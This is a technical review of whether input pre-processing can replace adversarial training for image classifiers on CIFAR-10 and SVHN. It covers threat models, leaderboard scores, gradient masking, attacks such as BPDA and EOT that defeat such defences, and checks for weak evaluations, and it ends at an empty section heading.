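# Input pre-processing as a substitute for adversarial training: results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

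## What is an input pre-processing defence, and what must it beat?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known since about 2014 that ordinary neural networks fail on such inputs, and the problem remains unsolved even for very small images.

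Defences fall largely into two families. In adversarial training, the developer generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, which multiplies the computation required. A pre-processing defence instead transforms every input before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of removing or disrupting whatever an attacker added. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the two as complementary strands of research, but many people would like pre-processing to be a substitute, because if it worked as well, they could use an ordinary classifier and skip adversarial training. Much of the evidence on whether it works as well comes from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two collections of small images.

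### What the attacker may do and know

Write $x$ for an image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label, and $f$ for a classifier that gives each class $c$ a score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a change $\delta$ with

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

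The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker may make. Usually these are every $\delta$ whose size is at most a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, and the result depends on how one measures size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Each pixel has red, green and blue values with 256 levels each, so the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and its usual budget is 0.5.

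These budgets allow very different changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, while spreading a length of 0.5 evenly over the image moves each value by only about 2.3 levels. However, the $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

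Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size (Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single layer), so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A defence can therefore raise that figure by making adversarial examples harder to find, without removing any.

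A defence's score also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the pre-processing step. A grey-box attacker has the classifier but does not know about the pre-processing, so they build adversarial examples against the classifier alone and hope these survive the transformation. A black-box attacker can only send queries, or attack a substitute network and try the results on the real one. Croce and colleagues assume the white-box setting throughout, and all the scores for adversarial training given below come from their work. A grey-box score for a pre-processing defence cannot be compared directly with these scores, because it measures how well the transformation disrupts an attack that was designed without considering it.

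### A transformation in front of the classifier

A pre-processing defence replaces $f(x)$ with $f(g(x))$. The transformation $g$ might round pixel values to a few levels, compress the image as a JPEG, resize it by a random amount, or add noise and then clean it with a generative model.

In the simplest arrangement, $f$ is not retrained, so anyone can add the defence to a network that somebody else trained. However, $g(x)$ differs slightly from the images $f$ was trained on, which tends to reduce clean accuracy. Training $f$ on transformed images can recover clean accuracy, but it ties the classifier to one $g$ and requires a training run, though an ordinary one that takes much less compute than adversarial training. Some work also puts a $g$ in front of an adversarially trained network. This may be useful, but $g$ is then not replacing adversarial training, and the proper comparison is with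 the same network without $g$.

The composition has an awkward effect on attacks. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z} L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)},$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. If $g$ rounds pixel values, its derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. The attacker's gradient vanishes while the adversarial examples may all still be there. This is gradient masking, and there are attacks built to get round it.

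Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, classifiers with any randomness in the forward pass, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. These rules exclude many proposed pre-processing defences, including pixel encodings that round, random resizing or masking, and cleaning with added noise. Croce and colleagues say that such defences often hinder gradient-based attacks without improving robustness much, and that no standard test works across all of them. They say they will relax the rules if such a test appears.

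So the leaderboard alone cannot settle whether pre-processing can replace adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the leaderboard's competitive models rely on adversarial training, and they attribute this to the exclusions. The absence of pre-processing from the top of the table mainly reflects the rules against entering it. Judging it requires evaluations designed for each defence individually.

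### PGD and adversarial training

The oldest of the standard gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$, the change that raises this approximation most is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

and it raises it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Every value moves by the full budget in whichever direction hurts. Each nudge does very little, but there are 3,072 of them and they all add up, which goes some way to explain why invisible changes are enough.

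The loss is not really linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and corrects its direction each time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big),$$

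where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\delta^0$ is a random starting point inside it. The projection pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the budget. It has work to do: in training they use ten steps of 2/255, which could carry a pixel value 20/255 away if nothing held it to 8/255.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training objective:

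$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted version of each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to do well on it. There is no formula for the inner maximum, because the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of its input, so PGD is used to approximate it. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. The search must also start again each time an image reappears in training, because the weights have changed and the previous worst case may now be harmless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

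Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Huang and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images gets worse during training even as the training loss keeps falling. They consider the most effective remedy so far to be adding millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. The best scores depend heavily on these images.

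Most groups now report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and the fourth relies on queries to the model instead of gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. AutoAttack is a somewhat harder test than PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust accuracy tends to be about one percentage point higher under a 40-step PGD attack.

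### CIFAR-10 and SVHN

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has images of the same size cropped from photographs of house numbers, and its classes are the ten digits. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) reports 73,257 training and 26,032 test images for SVHN. About 531,000 more labelled images are available for training.

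A $g$ that blurs or compresses an image, keeping only its coarse structure, should reduce clean accuracy less on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. A "7" is a couple of strokes in one colour on a fairly plain wall, and its outline identifies it. A frog among leaves has texture everywhere and can face any way. This difference can be described using matrix rank. An image channel is a matrix, and it has low rank when a sum of a few simple patterns, each a column profile multiplied by a row profile, reproduces it. An upright bar running the full height of a plain background needs just one such pattern. A digit should need a few, and the frog many. This argument is based on how the images look rather than on measurements, and slanted or curved strokes weaken it.

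Simple images can still be hard to defend. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) reports that adversarial training on SVHN collapsed at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.5 and above, although 0.5 is routine on CIFAR-10. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because many SVHN images are at an $\ell_2$ distance of only about 1 from a plausible image of a different digit. A perturbation of 0.5 could then move an image halfway to the other digit, which would make its label doubtful.

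Attacks seem to need more steps on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found this in its experiments and used 100 steps with ten random restarts on SVHN. A short PGD run may therefore overstate a defence's robust accuracy on SVHN.

### The scores to beat

The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 includes one undefended network, trained in the standard way, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

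At the other end, Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, using 300 million synthetic images. It still ranked first as of April 2026. Huang and colleagues have since come close in robust accuracy (72.03%), with higher clean accuracy (95.13%), using 50 million synthetic images.

MeanSparse adds an operator to the Bartoldson network after training, but its apparent gain of about a point disappears when an attack targets that operator. The modified network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel calls it the most robust model. RobustBench also records an attack tailored to the operator, which replaces its unhelpful gradient with a smooth substitute and lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the operator. A second MeanSparse entry, on a different base network, drops from 72.08% to 68.94%, while the base alone scores 71.07%.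 The operator sits inside the network, not at the input, but a pre-processing defence could fail in the same way.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Adversarial, no synthetic images | 84.62% | 55.27% | Huang and colleagues |
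| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Adversarial, 50 million synthetic images | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Adversarial, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

The second row matters as much as the last because a pre-processing defence is usually paired with a classifier trained on only the 50,000 original images. The fair comparison is plain adversarial training on the same images, which reaches about 55%. A defence that reached 60% against a competent white-box attack would be a real achievement, even if it fell well short of the record.

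Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, generally by more than the top leaderboard entries suggest. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the adversarially trained models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. A pre-processing step that lowered clean accuracy by two or three points would improve on this, provided that the robustness was real.

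Human performance also suggests a rough ceiling on robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 test images that their model got wrong under AutoAttack. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original label unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like another class. Had the same people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average score would have been 90.46%. This estimate is rough, since all three belonged to the research team and the images came from attacks on one particular network. Still, a claim of 95% robust accuracy at this budget is more likely to reflect a weak attack than a defence that outperforms people.

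*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 95.54% clean and 84.86% robust accuracy for the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. It also has the most useful figures for SVHN. At $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, adversarial training without synthetic images gives 92.87% clean accuracy and 56.83% under AutoAttack, a result from earlier work. Adding 50 million synthetic images raises these to 95.56% and 64.01%.

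It is hard to say how close 64.01% is to the current best on SVHN, because no maintained public leaderboard appears to rank SVHN classifiers under AutoAttack. The four $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ tracks that Bunzel lists for RobustBench in 2026 cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) run a leaderboard of 229 models that they trained themselves. It includes SVHN but focuses mainly on probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations. A classifier can do very well on that measure and still fail against an attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation.

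In 2019 SVHN had no agreed $\ell_\infty$ budget, according to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The 8/255 budget used on CIFAR-10 has since become common on SVHN too, but the choice of attack still varies, sometimes within one table. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) proposes a diffusion-based cleaning method and compares it with adversarially trained networks on SVHN. The networks are tested with AutoAttack, and the cleaning methods with PGD using gradients averaged over many random draws. Testing a randomised defence that way is reasonable, but a gap between two rows of such a table reflects the attacks as well as the defences.

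## How does an attacker get past a pre-processing step?

An attacker who knows the transformation $g$ can attack $f(g(x))$ as a single classifier. When $g$ is smooth, as a blur is, ordinary PGD is often enough, because the chain rule supplies the gradient. The attack is harder when $g$ masks the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences with claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Its techniques are still the standard tools.

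### How a gradient goes missing

Rounding is the simplest case, since its zero derivative wipes out the attacker's gradient in the chain rule.

Randomness causes a different problem because the gradient changes from run to run. If $g$ adds fresh noise or resizes the image by a random amount, a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of these random choices but not the values the defender will draw.

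A smooth, deterministic transformation can also be hard to differentiate if it has too many steps. Some defences clean an image with a loop that runs a neural network many times, each time on the previous output. The derivative of a loop with $T$ passes is a product of $T$ matrices, $J_g = J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1$. If every pass shrinks the gradient to 0.8 of its length, 50 passes leave about a hundred-thousandth of it. If every pass stretches it by a factor of 1.2, 50 passes multiply it by about 9,000. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so the gradient's size doesn't matter until the entries underflow to zero or become smaller than the rounding errors. The graphics card may run out of memory sooner, because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, needs the intermediate results of every pass.

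### BPDA: a stand-in for the derivative

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles transformations that have no usable derivative. The attacker chooses a smooth function $\tilde g$ whose output is close to that of $g$, and uses it only to compute derivatives. One step of the attack goes as follows.

1. Run the real transformation on the current image: $z = g(x+\delta)$.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at that point: $v = \nabla_z L(f(z),y)$.
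3. Carry it back through the stand-in: $\hat v = J_{\tilde g}(x+\delta)^{\top} v$.
4. Take the usual PGD step: $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat v)\big)$.

Compression and denoising usually return an image close to the one they receive, so attackers often use the identity function as the stand-in. Its matrix of derivatives is the identity matrix, so $\hat v = v$ and the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the processed image. Other transformations need a stand-in that matches them more closely. For thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s, Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt jumps from 0 to 1 with gradual increases.

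The forward pass has to use the real $g$. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker or useless when the stand-in replaced $g$ in both the forward and backward passes. The gradients then describe the classifier's behaviour on images it never receives.

A filter might round each pixel value to one of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1). A value of 0.20 then becomes 1/7, or 0.143. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the output at 0.143, so the quantiser's gradient is zero and plain PGD has no direction to follow. BPDA with an identity backward pass uses the classifier's gradient at 0.143 instead. If that gradient is positive for this pixel, meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, a step of 2/255 lifts the original value to 0.208, which still rounds to 0.143. The BPDA gradient has not changed, so a second step lifts the value to 0.216, just past the halfway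 point between the levels, and the output jumps to 2/7, or 0.286. If the attacker uses the full budget of 0.031, the pixel reaches 0.231 and rounds to the same level. The filter has then turned a change of 0.031 in the pixel into a change of 0.143 in the classifier's input, more than four times as large.

Other pixels are safer. A pixel at 0.15 would have to rise by 0.064, about twice the budget, to round up to the next level. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an upward push succeeds for about 22% of pixels, because each of the seven thresholds has a band of width 0.031 just below it. Each successful push changes the pixel by 0.143, so the average change over the image is 0.031, the same as with no filter. The quantiser concentrates the change in fewer pixels but does not reduce the average. This is only a rough guide, because real images do not have evenly spread values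 and a network may react differently to a few large changes than to many small ones. Still, it gives no reason to expect much protection from rounding once the attacker has a direction to push in.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, caution that BPDA suits functions that are already almost differentiable and is not a general method for optimising through any function. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, add that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack worse, since the gradient it supplies is not the true one. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker may have chosen a poor approximation of the pre-processing step.

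### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Write $g_r$ for a transformation that depends on a random draw $r$. The attacker wants a change that works on average over the draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f(g_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x)),y\big).$$

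At every PGD step, the attacker makes $n$ new draws, computes a gradient for each, and steps in the direction of their average. If $g_r$ is also non-differentiable, the attacker computes each of these gradients with BPDA.

Averaging the gradient over more random draws makes its sign much more reliable. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a standard deviation five times the size of its mean. A single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time, averaging 20 draws raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. The computation grows in proportion, so 100 PGD steps with 100 draws each take 10,000 gradient computations per image. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used up to 100 draws against the randomised defence named in the title and saw no consistent gain beyond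 that.

To get past a defence that randomises its input, an attacker must average over the randomness within each step of the attack. Mixup Inference, for example, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's outputs over the blends. The original adaptive attack on it ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, leaving a reported accuracy of roughly 57% on CIFAR-10. Averaging perturbations that have each failed is unlikely to produce one that works. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole blending process, with fresh images at every step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network with no defence.

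### Getting through a long computation

To get past a long loop with the least computation, an attacker can apply BPDA to the whole loop at once. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, and claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. It dismissed an attack on the whole system because gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradient instead of differentiating through the loop, and accuracy fell to 9%.

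Another method, reparameterisation, suits a $g$ that projects images onto a restricted set, such as the outputs of an image generator. The attacker writes $x = h(u)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(u)) = h(u)$. This removes the loop from the calculation, and the attacker can search over $u$ using the gradient of $f(h(u))$. The method requires $g$ to project accurately. Defense-GAN, tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST, altered images that it should have left unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against it instead and succeeded on only 45% of images.

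Checkpointing gives the exact gradient when memory is the only obstacle. On the forward run, the attacker stores only the image at the start of each pass and discards the network's internal results. On the backward run, they start from the last pass, recompute its internal results from the stored image, carry the gradient back through it, then discard those results and repeat for the previous pass. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes at the usual precision, so a hundred checkpoints take just over a megabyte. The recomputation adds roughly one forward run. If the loop adds noise, the attacker must also store the noise or its random seed, or the recomputed pass will not match the original. These details matter in attacks on diffusion purification, which runs a large network repeatedly. Checkpointing does not help when the gradient vanishes, because it computes the same gradient as ordinary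 backpropagation.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because such attacks take longer to run, though developers sometimes cite this as protection. If two defences have the same number of adversarial examples, and finding one takes one second for the first defence and ten for the second, the second is no more robust.

### Attacking a simpler copy

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the defence's gradient. They build a copy of the system without the part that masks the gradient, attack the copy, and try the resulting images on the real defence. Adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks, and a classifier with a mild filter in front is very similar to the same classifier without it. The attacker can also keep most of the defence. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues replaced only the rule that combines the predictions from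 different layers.

When the copy is the bare classifier, the images are the same as those a grey-box attacker would produce. Unlike the grey-box attacker, the white-box attacker can choose the copy with the defence in mind, test the images on the full system, and use them as starting points for a further search.

### What AutoAttack tests

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to prevent failures caused by badly chosen settings. Two of the four use APGD, a form of PGD whose step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set points in the search, if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

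One APGD attack uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss underflows to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes no prediction. The other attack therefore uses the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{c\neq y}s_c}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

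where $s_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out. The standard version of AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. The choice of loss can decide the whole result: one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the other.

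FAB, the search for the smallest change, also relies on gradients. Square, the query attack, uses random search with 5,000 queries. For all but one of 49 deterministic models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten points lower.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and dropped FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. They also changed Square to accept or reject each move based on its average effect over 20 runs. The randomised version in the released software runs only APGD with EOT and leaves out Square, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024). A user who runs the standard version on a randomised defence gets a warning that is easy to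 miss.

A good AutoAttack score does not validate a pre-processing defence, because none of the four attacks replaces a missing derivative. If $g$ rounds, APGD and FAB receive zero gradients, and the evaluation depends on Square alone. If $g$ is also random, Square becomes less effective too. Twenty draws may be too few for a very noisy defence. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models but also lists a best known accuracy for each.

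Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack built by hand. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of these defences, and it only partially broke two that the hand-built attacks broke completely. The hand-built attacks used no new techniques, and no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping attacks simple and close to plain gradient descent, including the pre-processing in the attack where possible, and choosing a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Many of the defences' designers had instead reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, which is a poor test because one can always design a fragile defence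 that stops a given attack.

### Masking without a non-differentiable part

Boytsov and colleagues found masking in a design with no rounding, randomness or long loops, so checking a design for these features is not enough to rule masking out. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser consists of standard convolutional layers with a skip connection, a path that carries the input directly to the output. Engineers normally add such connections to help gradients flow. The team kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of around one millionth.

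The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, at a budget of 8/255. The last column is for an ensemble of three such systems, from which the defence picks one at random for each run. The figures come from 500 test images and have margins of error of up to six points.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end | Random choice of three, with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|
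| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 0% | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75% | 70% (EOT, plus Square) |
| Square | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from queries | 3% | 5% | 64% |
| BPDA | not run | 0% | 3% |

The front end did not measurably reduce clean accuracy and appeared to give almost complete protection against PGD, but BPDA, using the identity function in place of the front end on the backward pass, found an adversarial example for every image. Square showed that the single system was vulnerable but failed against the random ensemble, so even a combination of gradient and query attacks greatly overestimated the ensemble's robustness.

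Weak adversarial training of the classifier made the defence look even more robust than it was. With a training budget of 2/255, a random ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's randomised gradient attacks plus Square, 17 percentage points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench and about equal to the rough estimate of human performance. Adversarial images made against the classifier without its front end, then transferred to the ensemble, reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

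Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none. A possible explanation is that two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. The function $x + 0.001\sin(x/0.0005)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between $-1$ and 3. A front end with such fine ripples would hardly alter an image but could still send PGD in the wrong direction. Training on PGD examples might encourage these ripples, since making PGD fail lowers the training loss just as real robustness would. This mechanism is a conjecture, but it would explain why the identity works so well as a stand-in for the front end.

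### Signs of a weak evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Random sampling within the budget should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the change is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image entirely.

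The skip-connection front end showed two of these signs. Query-based attacks were more effective than gradient attacks on the single system, whereas on an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 gradient attacks were stronger, as expected (42% accuracy under true gradients and 53% under estimated ones). Accuracy also stayed above zero at a budget of 1, which allows any image. Tramèr and colleagues add another sign: an adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence is probably badly adapted. Gradients that look meaningful to people are not reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues found recognisable class features in the gradients of a defence they later broke.

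These signs are not always present, so Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues devised a test of the attack itself in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. The procedure for each test image $x$ is as follows.

1. Sample some images well inside the permitted distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$, and others at exactly that distance.
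2. Pass them all through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put $x$ and the inner images in one class and the boundary images in the other. Skip $x$ if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class network, starting from $x$.

Every boundary image is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a competent attack should find one. The test does not change the pre-processing step $g$, so any masking caused by $g$ is still there. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The tester also runs a random search with about as many queries. If that does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

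The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. One of these attacks scored 0.04, and its code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Freezing these statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues later applied the test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which passed on only 60% of images.

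Passing the test proves less than failing it. Zimmermann and colleagues report two flawed evaluations that passed. One used a sound attack but gave it the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so on misclassified images the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this flaw because its two-class network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and the testers could not make the task harder.

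### Attacks can be wrong too

An error in an attack can make a defence look weaker than it is. Stochastic Activation Pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network, was one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues reported breaking in 2018. Their reimplementation left out a step in which the defence averages its output over many runs. To recover the published clean accuracy, they then had to double a setting that controls how many units survive, which should have alerted them to the error. Dhillon, who co-wrote the defence paper, and Carlini, who co-wrote the attack paper, showed that the original attack does not work on the correct version. A new BPDA attack, which ignores the pruning on the backward pass, still reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

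The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues had a more basic error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow with every stage. Some reached ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, who co-authored the defence, found the bug. In the corrected version, one script saves the adversarial images to disk, and a separate script loads them, compares them with the original images and tests them on the unmodified defence.

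## Do fixed filters and pixel encodings hold?

The oldest pre-processing defences rely on adversarial changes being small. A filter that removes an image's fine detail may also remove the change, and people can usually still recognise the photograph. Pixel encodings keep the detail but give the network each pixel value in a form that should make small changes harder to exploit. Most of these methods date from 2017 and 2018, as do the attacks that broke several of them. Much of the testing used images far larger than those in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so evidence on small images is limited or missing for some methods.

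### How the filters work

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes. One averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops of the image, and the other four remove or replace detail.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to try to undo small changes. Guo and colleagues kept three bits per value, which gives eight levels, as in the earlier rounding example.

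JPEG compression rounds patterns instead of pixels. It splits each colour channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checks. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size $q$, with larger steps for the fine patterns because people barely notice when these disappear. If an attacker shifts a weight from $C$ to $C+c$, the compressed image contains

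$$q\cdot\mathrm{round}\big((C+c)/q\big),$$

and the attack has no effect on that weight if this equals $q\cdot\mathrm{round}(C/q)$.

In *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Gao (2021) set $q = 16\varepsilon$ for the patterns that carry most of the image, because no weight changes by more than $8\varepsilon$ if no pixel in the block changes by more than $\varepsilon$. They designed their filter for a budget of about 1/255, which gives a step of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At 8/255 the same rule gives a step of 128, which would remove every pattern with a weight below 64. A CIFAR-10 image has only 16 blocks per channel, so it has little detail to lose.

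Even this step size guarantees nothing unless the original weight is already a multiple of $q$. Most weights lie between two multiples, and a smaller change can push some of them over a rounding threshold. An attacker who ignores the compression will rarely target those weights. If their change is spread evenly over all 64 patterns, no weight moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and rounding removes most of the change. An attacker who knows the table of step sizes can concentrate on the weights that are easiest to push over a threshold.

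Total variance minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. It solves

$$\min_z\; \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $M$ is 1 for a pixel it keeps and 0 for one it drops, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns. The first term keeps the new image $z$ close to the surviving pixels, and the second makes it smooth. The hope is that an adversarial change is too fine to survive the smoothing.

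Image quilting rebuilds the picture entirely from pieces of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches, each 5 by 5 pixels, from clean training photographs. For each position in the input, the filter finds the most similar patches, picks one, and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The finished image contains no pixels that the attacker has touched, but the attacker still influences which patches the filter chooses.

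### The filters under attack

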